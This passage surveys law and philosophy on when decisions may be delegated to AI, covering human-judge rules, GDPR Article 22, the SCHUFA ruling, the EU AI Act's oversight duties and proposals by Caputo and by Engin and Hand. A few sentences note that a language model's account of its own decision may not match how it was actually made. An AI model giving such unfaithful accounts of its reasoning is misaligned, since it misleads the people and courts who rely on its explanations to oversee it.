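Several legal systems reserve at least some court decisions for human judges. France's 1978 data protection law barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. In 2022, China's Supreme People's Court told courts that AI may assist judges but must not decide in their place, however advanced the technology becomes. In India, the Kerala High Court's July 2025 policy forbids judges in the state's district courts from using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment, and requires the courts to record each use of an AI tool.

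Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argued in a 2025 report that AI should not replace human judges. Such reports advise governments but don't bind them. *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge* (Farooqui, 2026) treats a human judge as a safeguard of a fair trial, which would give defendants a right they could rely on in court.

China's phrase about advanced technology means that its rule would bar machines from judging even if they became able to do it well. Only the view that some judgments belong to humans fully supports this, since Moor and Huq would want to reconsider the rule once machines judged better. One could also defend the rule as a way of making sure that somebody answers for each judgment. But it leaves open how much of the work the judge must do. A judge who signs a machine's draft after five minutes has arguably complied,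 though Kerala's records would at least help a higher court find out that this had happened.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who get their work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or to do something equally damaging, "shall be taken by a human being". Platforms must also give the staff who oversee their automated systems the authority to overrule those systems' decisions, and must not punish staff for using it. A worker who loses an account is entitled to written reasons and can request a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

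Susienka's argument fits this rule well, because losing an account can mean losing one's whole income. The concern about domination also fits, since a courier has little power over the company that runs the app. But the directive lets software set pay and hand out jobs. A courier who gets fewer and fewer deliveries would have to argue that this is as damaging as a suspension. Ordinary employees don't benefit from the directive and have to rely mainly on data protection and employment law.

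In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it puzzling that lawmakers in Europe and the United States insist most strongly on human involvement when the stakes are highest. Lobel points to substantial evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields, including health care, transport and public administration. This is a good objection to defending these rules as a way to reduce mistakes. It is weaker against the view that a courier is owed a person's attention, or that a platform should not be able to dismiss thousands of people without a person having to make that decision.

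With weapons, too, states have been most willing to commit themselves on the gravest decision. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their countries' commitments on other weapons are looser. A US Defense Department directive, revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each attack. China told UN negotiators in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition was so narrow that it excluded any weapon a person could still switch off.

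Pope Leo's rule against entrusting lethal decisions to machines would justify the nuclear commitment, and so would the view that people should not hand over powers they can't take back. Neither government offered a way to check that the other was complying. The commitment also doesn't cover the systems that warn a president of an attack. If one of them misidentifies the moon as missiles, as the American radar did in 1960, a human may still decide to launch because of that error.

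### Human review on request

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is the best-known rule on machine decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The refusal of a benefit or a loan would normally count. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody objects, but the ban has three exceptions. A machine may decide if:

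- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards; or
- the person has explicitly consented.

A person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision if the organisation relies on a contract or on consent. If it relies on a law instead, that law must protect people's rights, but Article 22 doesn't specify how. An EU country could therefore pass a statute introducing something like New Zealand's benefit system, and whether a claimant could get a human to look at the case would depend largely on that statute.

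None of the four views explains this arrangement on its own. The ban reflects the idea that people are owed a human decision. The exception for legislation fits the view that authority comes from the governed, because it lets a parliament choose where machines may make decisions. The exception for consent is the hardest to defend where people have no real alternative, although EU law treats consent as valid only if the person gives it freely.

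The ban covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities have advised that a company can't avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. They say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. It is harder to say whether the ban applies when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it.

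In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a German woman who had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA answered only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that the bank had made the decision, not SCHUFA. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to make a contract. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in the law, because the agency would say that it had not decided and the bank would not know how the score worked.

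This ruling brings the law closer to Moor's broad sense of deciding, because what settles the outcome now matters, not only who signs. It could reach well beyond credit. If Nevada were in the EU and its referees changed only 1% of the tool's drafts, a claimant could argue that they drew strongly on the tool. But the court did not say how much reliance counts as drawing strongly. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal, so the ruling doesn't settle whether it also covers a bank that departs from the score one time in five.

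### Europe's proposed changes and Britain's new rule

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The article would state when machine decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban. An early draft by the member states' governments dropped the restructuring. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

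A May 2026 draft by the Council of the EU (2026), where the governments negotiate, kept the language of a right but addressed when a machine decision counts as "necessary" for a contract. On a strict reading, a lender can't call automation necessary if a person could have assessed the application, and a person nearly always could. An explanatory passage in the draft rejects that reading, so a company could automate a decision even if a human could make it. If several automated methods would work equally well, the company should choose the least intrusive. This would make a narrow exception to the ban broad while leaving the ban itself unchanged.

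None of this is law yet. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), and the two then have to negotiate. As of December 2026, Article 22 still applies as the EU passed it in 2016.

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Section 80* replaced Article 22 with new provisions, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A general restriction remains only for significant decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. For other significant decisions, an organisation may let a machine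 decide if it tells people about the decision and lets them respond, contest it and get a human to intervene. The law firm Littler expects this to make automated decisions significantly easier for employers in Britain than in the EU.

If the warehouse worker applied for a new job in Britain, the employer could let a program reject her without her consent. She could still ask for a person to step in, which would give her much the same protection as an EU applicant whose employer relied on one of the exceptions. But the EU employer has to find a justification before it automates, whereas in Britain it is up to the applicant to complain afterwards, and many people never do.

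Supporters of the instrumental view would probably prefer the British rule, because it lets an organisation use whichever decision-maker does better and offers a remedy for individual mistakes. They should still want evidence that the machine does better, which the new rule does not itself require. The Act's safeguards also apply only to decisions made without "meaningful" human involvement, and ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. A government could therefore exempt a class of decisions from the safeguards by declaring that a brief human check is enough.

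### Systems a human must be able to overrule

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the system as well as the individual decision. It classes some uses as high-risk, including deciding who is eligible for public benefits, choosing between job applicants and helping courts to apply the law. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

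This law best matches the view that AI may decide only while people can correct it. It doesn't generally require a human to make or check each decision, so an agency could let a machine decide every claim while trained staff watched for faults. The exception is AI that recognises people at a distance, for example from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though some uses by police and border authorities are exempt. For courts, the Act's preamble adds that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity", but a preamble guides interpretation and creates no duty by itself.

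It is doubtful that this kind of oversight works in practice, because reviewers often miss a machine's mistakes, and the duty does not apply yet. It was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit and law enforcement among the areas affected. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

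Many systems will have even longer to comply. Under the European Union regulation, a hiring program that reaches the market in November 2027 can stay on sale indefinitely without meeting these requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if nobody changes them. So an employer or agency has some reason to keep an old system rather than replace it with a better one that must meet the new rules.

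### A right to contest or to an explanation

Some laws let people challenge an automated decision without guaranteeing that a human will review it. Green reported in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that many countries had copied the GDPR's approach to fully automated decisions. Laws and proposals in Bahrain, Brazil, Québec, Uganda and the United States did not forbid these decisions but required protections for the people affected. Of the 19 policies Green discussed in this group, 12 explicitly included a right to human intervention. Brazil's data protection law lets people ask for a review of an automated decision, but in 2019 the president vetoed a clause that would have required a person to carry it out, so another program can do the review.

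A supporter of the instrumental view could accept an appeal to a second program if that program caught more mistakes than an official would, but Susienka could not, because no person would have considered the case. Such an appeal also does little to prevent domination if the same company controls both programs.

To contest a decision, people need to know something about how the machine reached it. An Austrian phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If the credit agency claimed that this would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the information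 to a regulator or court, which would decide what she could see.

Rawls's requirement that power be justified in terms citizens can follow supports such a right, as does Danaher's worry about systems nobody understands, although both were concerned more with governments than with phone companies. The ruling requires an explanation of the procedure that was *actually* applied, which is hard to give when a language model made the decision. A credit agency can calculate how its score would have changed if someone's income had been higher, but a language model's account of its own decision may not match how the decision was made.

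The AI Act contains another right to an explanation, for people significantly affected by decisions based on most kinds of high-risk system. The 2026 amendment did not postpone this right, but it postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

### Disclosure alone

Other rules do not change a machine's role and require only that somebody know about it. The Loomis ruling of 2016 comes close to this. Eric Loomis was sentenced to six years in prison in Wisconsin after pleading guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and the judge mentioned his high COMPAS score. Loomis objected that he could not examine how the score worked. The state's Supreme Court rejected his challenge, saying he could check the answers and public records used to produce it.

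The court also required the reports that judges receive to include a written warning that the maker keeps the method secret, that the score describes groups, that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about how it classifies minority offenders. The warning informs the judge but doesn't help the defendant test the score. It is also hard to tell whether a judge has followed the ruling's other condition, that the score must not determine the sentence. Loomis's judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and he may have been right, but people are bad at knowing what influenced them.

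The ruling makes most sense on the instrumental view, which favours giving judges any information that improves their sentences. That justification depends on evidence that the scores improve sentences, and the later trial in Dane County, also in Wisconsin, found no such benefit from a different risk score used for bail.

New York City relies on disclosure to regulate automated hiring tools. Since July 2023, employers there who use certain tools to screen applicants have had to notify them, commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit summaries from 18 and notices from 13. That doesn't prove the others broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An applicant who sees no notice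 can't tell whether the employer used no automated tool or decided the law didn't apply. Disclosure could support consent if applicants received it and could use it to choose another employer.

### Whether the right has failed

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Jeremias Adams-Prassl considers the reasons people give for the right in Article 22, from more accurate decisions to the protection of individual dignity, and concludes that the right has failed on all counts. He would have the law protect *human agency*, people's ability to shape and challenge the systems that decide about them, rather than human decisions as such. He thinks the law should involve people before, after and above the loop, as well as "in the loop", where each decision is made.

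Before the loop, a benefits office could consult claimants and staff on whether to automate and which mistakes matter most. After the loop, a claimant could challenge a refusal. Above the loop, an independent body could monitor error rates across all claims and suspend the program if they rose. A body with that power over the whole scheme might have stopped Robodebt in 2017, when individual appeals did not.

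The proposal specifies who chooses the machine's goals and thresholds, which most of these laws leave open. Views that hold that authority comes from the governed support it more strongly than they support Article 22, since people have little control when a human reviewer applies rules the public never saw. Huq would also welcome the shift towards supervising whole systems.

But "failed on all counts" seems too harsh. The woman in the SCHUFA case used Article 22 to challenge a score that a powerful company refused to explain, and her case changed the legal position of anyone whose lender relies heavily on such a score. The right may also work better as a threat than as a procedure, because an organisation that must offer human review has some reason to build a system its staff can understand. Human involvement before and above the loop mostly protects people as a group, so it would probably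 have come too late for Catherine Taylor.

Huq complained in 2020 that no jurisdiction had precisely defined the right to a human decision, and *The right to human decision* warns that the line between human and AI decisions is becoming harder to draw as people and AI work together. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights* suggests that the right may be developing into an international human right, but notes that it is controversial whether new digital rights can become human rights at all. If this one did, courts would have to decide whether a machine's ruling counts as a human decision when an official has edited one sentence of it.

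## What would justify delegating a decision

To rule on an edited draft, a court would need some account of when and why a human decision matters. Two recent proposals each offer one. Nicholas Caputo, a researcher at Oxford, borrows the rules that American law applies when Congress hands power to expert agencies. Zeynep Engin and David Hand, a computer scientist and a statistician in London, describe decisions that no government may hand to a machine.

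### Tests from administrative law

Congress can't work out for itself how much of each chemical is safe to breathe, so it creates an agency to decide. The agency then knows more than the legislators and judges who are supposed to control it, and it may drift from its purpose, for instance by growing too close to the industry it regulates. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that people who delegate to AI face the same two problems. He draws five lessons from administrative law, the body of law that controls such agencies:

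- An agency needs enough freedom to use its expertise, but not so much that it chooses its own objectives.
- Congress should delegate for a limited purpose. It must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and must be extremely explicit if it wants the agency to settle a "major question". It may be best not to delegate some matters at all.
- Procedure can partly make up for a lack of understanding. A judge who can't tell whether a safety limit is right can still check that the agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons, not ones it made up afterwards.
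- The people affected should have a chance to comment, partly because they know things the agency doesn't.
- Relying on someone with more expertise is not always a bad idea.

In the warehouse worker's state, the legislature would decide whether unsafe conditions can ever excuse a resignation and tell the program what else to consider. Unions and employers would comment on the instructions. A court could then check that the ruling dealt with both her complaints about staffing.

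Caputo writes about using AI to help govern AI, not about judging people. In one of his examples, a company has to decide how capable a system must be before it needs a full safety evaluation. An AI could do the research and propose a threshold, but an accountable human might still have to accept or reject it. He calls his analysis preliminary and leaves the rules for deciding when to delegate to later work.

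Courts apply these tests more loosely than the wording suggests. The US Supreme Court struck down two statutes in 1935 for lacking an intelligible principle, but it struck down no others on that ground until at least 2025. It has accepted instructions as vague as regulating in the "public interest". New Zealand's broad law on automating benefit decisions would probably pass.

The demand for true reasons is the weakest point. A court can read an agency's emails and question its officials under oath, but a language model's account of its own decision can be false without anyone having lied. Caputo hopes that research into models' inner workings will eventually give people more insight into an AI's reasons than they have into an official's. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) is more cautious, noting that a record of stated reasoning may not describe how the decision was made. It proposes testing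 such records by experiment, as an agency could by rewriting the worker's statement in standard English.

### The non-delegable core

*The Non-Delegable Core* (Engin and Hand, 2025) argues that some functions must stay under human authority because democratic legitimacy requires it, and not because AI lacks the ability. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, set out which decisions belong to this core. They are decisions that involve:

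- fundamental rights;
- coercive power;
- irreversible consequences; or
- moral judgement that depends on context and that nobody can fully specify in advance.

A human must take part in making such a decision, not just supervise from a distance or review the result afterwards. The reasoning is that governing authority is legitimate only if a person answers for how it is used, and can be punished, removed or overruled. A machine can't be held responsible in this way. Having one AI check another doesn't help, because the chain of authority still doesn't end in a person. Making the machine more consistent or more open doesn't help either, because it doesn't change who answers for the decision. Weizenbaum thought that computers lacked something a judge needs, but Engin and colleagues leave open whether machines could judge as well as people.

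Engin and Hand describe a paradox in which human authority is hardest to keep over the most capable systems, because people become less able to second-guess a system and more tempted to defer to it as it improves. They suggest new institutions to counter this, including AI audit courts and algorithmic juries.

The argument is weakest where it infers that someone must be present when a decision is made because someone must answer for it. A minister answers for thousands of decisions that officials make without her, and Engin and colleagues treat this traditional arrangement as a clear form of accountability. If she can answer for an official she has never met, she could perhaps answer for a program she has approved. They could reply that each official is answerable too, and that nobody was clearly responsible for Robodebt once people stopped reviewing the debt notices. That is a good practical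 reason to keep a person involved in the decision, but it doesn't show that legitimacy always requires one.

The boundary is also unclear. Engin and colleagues leave others to work out where the core begins in criminal justice, immigration and welfare. Read literally, "coercive power" would cover a parking fine. A government could also comply with the wording of the rule by having an official sign off on an AI's decisions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which proposes what AI developers should disclose about the work they hand to AI, warns that formal human authorisation may not guarantee that a human made the decision. It suggests testing staff by planting flawed proposals.

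A system can also enter the core without anyone deciding that it should. *Towards Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) describes credit-scoring tools that lenders classified as decision support but that gradually became the real decision-makers as staff deferred to them. The paper proposes measuring how much authority a system has in practice and changing the rules when that authority crosses a threshold. Nevada, for example, could treat its appeals tool as the decision-maker if referees changed fewer than 3% of its drafts.

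### Six conditions

A third proposal concerns people who let AI agents book their travel or manage their contracts. In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), Mateescu proposes that the delegation should have limits and that users should authorise it, be able to revoke it, be able to follow and contest what the agent does, and keep the skills to supervise it. These conditions are sensible, but here the person who delegates also lives with the results. When an agency delegates a benefit decision, the claimant lives with the results, so the agency's consent can't replace hers.

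Six conditions recur across these proposals and the four views. Huq's well-calibrated machine decision covers some of them, and Rost's six tests cover most of the others.

| Condition | Who insists on it most | What it would take in a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Shown competence on the actual task | People who choose decision-makers by results | A trial on real claims, with error rates for each group |
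| A goal set by people | Moor, and people who think authority comes from the governed | Legislators say how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful payment |
| Authorisation | People who think authority comes from the governed | A statute that names the decisions and expires unless renewed |
| Reasons and appeal | People who think authority comes from the governed | A letter the claimant can disprove, and someone able to reverse the decision |
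| A named person answerable | Engin and colleagues, and people who think some judgements belong only to humans | An official who can lose their post over the program's mistakes |
| Power to withdraw | People who would let AI decide only while they can correct it | A way to stop the program, and staff who can take over |

Authorisation doesn't guarantee that people accept the goal. When Britain cancelled school exams in 2020, the government used an algorithm to award grades. The algorithm kept national results close to those of earlier years, so a pupil's grade depended partly on how her school had done in the past. *The Digital Gorilla* recounts that a public outcry forced the government to go back to teachers' assessments. An elected government had approved the system, but many pupils thought a grade should reflect their own work. Authorisation also needs enforcement. Sienicki and Sienicki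 point out that written limits work only if procedures and technical controls back them up.

Some of the conditions conflict. The most accurate program may be the hardest to explain. Abiri would make reasons, participation and review requirements equal to accuracy, while Huq would accept a less personal process if it made fewer mistakes. Appeals can introduce errors as well as correct them. Giving the government the power to withdraw a program threatens judicial independence. Engin and Hand describe a paradox in which competence conflicts with answerability, because the official who answers for an excellent program may be unable to tell when it is wrong.

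These conflicts are easier to settle for a particular decision than in general. Competence should usually come first, because there is little reason to use a program that decides badly, but competence can't replace authorisation. The list also leaves out human attention, which Susienka thinks people are owed. An agency could meet all six conditions without anyone having thought about the warehouse worker.

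### A contract dispute between two firms

Two firms disagree about a $9,000 penalty for a late delivery and agree to let a program settle it. Delegation is easiest to justify here because both firms have authorised the program, the contract sets the goal, either firm can refuse to use the program next time, and the supplier can be held responsible for the program's faults. Engin and colleagues say their core does not apply where no fundamental right, coercive power or irreversible consequence is at stake. None of these is at stake here unless a court has to enforce the result.

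The right to appeal is the condition that AI arbitration meets least well, though human arbitration also meets it poorly. American courts can overturn an award if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, misbehaved or was biased, but they generally can't review the reasoning. David Horton, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), doubts that one invented citation would be enough to overturn an award. Firms that want protection against mistakes should include a right to appeal in their contract.

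The firms should be free to do this, but the law is moving the other way. In September 2026 California banned arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, according to CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026). Legislators passed the ban by 75 votes to 0 and 40 to 0, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026). The American Arbitration Association may now have to show that the arbitrators who sign its AI-drafted awards delegate none of their decision-making. The ban applies to arbitrators, so it may not stop two firms from doing without one. But Amy Schmitz, another law professor, told Bloomberg Government that it is questionable whether an award no human had signed would be enforceable under federal law. Horton thinks a categorical state ban might conflict with federal law.

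None of the four views requires a ban this broad when both firms are willing. Such a ban makes more sense for the many consumers and employees who have to accept arbitration to get a phone contract or a job. The conclusion about the two firms would change if evidence showed that one had no real alternative, or that the program favoured regular customers. Someone could test for that favouritism by swapping the parties' names and checking whether the award changed.

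People who think some judgements belong only to humans could mostly accept this delegation. Susienka's argument concerns high-stakes decisions about people, and a company has no dignity to overlook. Weizenbaum's objection is also weakest here, because a penalty for lateness has little to do with what it is like to have a body.

### A welfare claim

Refusing a benefit can make someone lose their home, while granting it takes nothing from the claimant. An agency could therefore let a program grant claims by itself but send every proposed refusal to a person.

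In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, the machine wrongly refused 480 people and rightly refused 1,800. Under this arrangement it would pay the other 7,720 immediately, and officials would read 2,280 files instead of 10,000. Suppose the officials review poorly, reversing only one in ten of the wrong refusals and 5% of the right ones. The agency would then wrongly refuse 432 people and wrongly pay 290. Officials working alone wrongly refused 800 and wrongly paid 300, so the arrangement makes fewer errors of both kinds.

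The comparison with the machine working alone is closer. These reviewers reverse 48 wrongful refusals but add 90 wrongful payments, which is worthwhile only if a wrongful refusal is at least about twice as bad as a wrongful payment. Good reviewers would make the case for human review much stronger, and the agency can test its own by planting wrong refusals among their cases. It would also have to audit a sample of the approved claims, since dishonest claimants would soon learn what the program accepts.

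This arrangement can meet all six conditions if a statute names the decisions the program may make and the refusal letters give reasons that claimants can answer. It would also have slowed Robodebt, because a person would have had to approve every debt. But Engin and colleagues give a single welfare determination as an example of a decision in their core, so they might object to automatic grants as well. That seems too strict, because a claimant who promptly receives the right money has little reason to want an official involved.

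The agency should automate less if the program refused one group far more often than officials did, as with the migrants whose records it misread. It could automate more if reviewers wrongly overturned more refusals than they corrected, and a second program caught more of the mistakes. That evidence would persuade Huq. Susienka could accept automatic grants, and perhaps automatic refusals for people who chose to have the program decide, but she would still want a person to take responsibility for rejecting the warehouse worker's account of the night shift.

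### A criminal sentence

A prison sentence meets all four of Engin and colleagues' criteria, and it also fails several of the six conditions, whatever program the court uses. Nobody has a list of correct prison sentences to test a program against. The law often gives judges several goals, such as deterrence and rehabilitation, without ranking them. And a government that can withdraw or alter the program can put pressure on the court.

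A judge should therefore decide the sentence, but a machine could still help, for example by showing what other judges did in similar cases. An experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites, found that people relied less on an AI's mistaken advice if they had to decide before seeing it, although they preferred designs that didn't require this. So a court could require judges to record a provisional sentence before they see the machine's output, even if they would rather not.

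Strong evidence could change this verdict for someone who chooses decision-makers by results. Legislators would first have to rank the goals of punishment. Experiments would then have to show that the program's sentences served those goals better than judges' sentences, without treating any group worse. Randomly selecting defendants to have a program set their prison terms would be hard to justify, so researchers would probably have to begin with closed cases or minor penalties. Volokh would still require a constitutional change.

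Evidence of this kind could not satisfy most people who think some judgements belong only to humans. Weizenbaum would reject the program even if every sentence was right, and apparently so would Lord Sumption. Susienka might accept it if a defendant who had reason to fear a biased judge chose the machine. But courts would have to be careful about such choices, because a defendant who could either wait eight months in jail for a judge or see the machine the next day would not be choosing freely.

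### The choice of a society's laws

If people must set the goals, they can't delegate the choice of laws as a whole, because laws set the goals by which people judge every other decision. Moor agrees, although he otherwise favours whichever decision-maker does better. Nor can anyone show that an AI is competent to choose laws, because people who disagree about what laws are for will disagree about which laws are good. Engin and colleagues add that a government can build a system so deeply into public life that later citizens can't reverse it, and those citizens would then live under an authority they didn't choose.

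Machines can still draft bills, forecast costs and find contradictions between statutes. A legislature could also let a machine set technical rules, such as how often factories must inspect a type of boiler, if the legislature gives it a narrow instruction and reviews that instruction every few years. Caputo's distinction between ordinary and major questions is useful for deciding which rules to delegate, even if courts have trouble applying it.

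No test score would change the verdict on the main question, but evidence about people could justify delegating more decisions. One example would be a record of legislators who understood the machine's boiler rules, sometimes overruled them, and managed without the machine when they switched it off. Even then, the authority should be temporary, for the sake of people too young to vote on it.

Someone who thinks only humans should make certain judgements could accept a machine's help with drafting laws, but would probably never accept a machine making them. Susienka's concern about people losing practice in judging applies here to every citizen.

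### Who has to prove what

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, say officials should ask whether a program would bring "demonstrable improvements over the status quo", not whether it is perfect. They also require goals that can be stated precisely, and relevant, up-to-date data. Their test puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the change, but a flawed program can still pass it. In The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), they argue that human judgement is itself opaque, biased and often unaccountable. They add that the US tax agency estimated in early 2022 that it had a backlog of up to 35 million returns from the year before.

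Doing nothing therefore needs a justification too. Engin and colleagues accept this even though they hold that a core of decisions should not be delegated. They write that a state also fails the public when it declines to use a system that would materially improve people's lives. But a slow or biased office could also hire staff, simplify its rules or train its officials better, and a fair comparison would include these options alongside doing nothing and buying a program.

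How much proof an agency should demand before letting a program make decisions depends on how quickly the agency would notice a mistake. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a program would prevent 320 wrongful refusals a year, and a 20% chance that it has a hidden fault that would cause 1,000 extra a year. Starting now would prevent 56 a year on average. Suppose a year's trial, in which the program's answers have no effect, would reliably reveal the fault. If the agency would notice the fault within a year anyway, the trial only delays the benefit. If the agency took four years to notice, about as long as Robodebt lasted, starting now would prevent 224 wrongful refusals on average over those years, and running the trial first would prevent 768.

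The agency and its supplier should carry the burden of proof, because they have the files and can run the tests, whereas a claimant sees only her own letter. But the same reasoning applies to the officials the program would replace. Few agencies know how often their staff wrongly refuse people, and an agency that has never checked can't claim that a program is worse than its staff.

Proof that AI gets better results doesn't settle who has the right to decide. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai advise administrators to consider whether a program will cause public controversy and to plan for it. Someone who thinks authority comes from the governed would treat that controversy as a possible reason to stop, and would expect administrators to persuade the public before starting the program.
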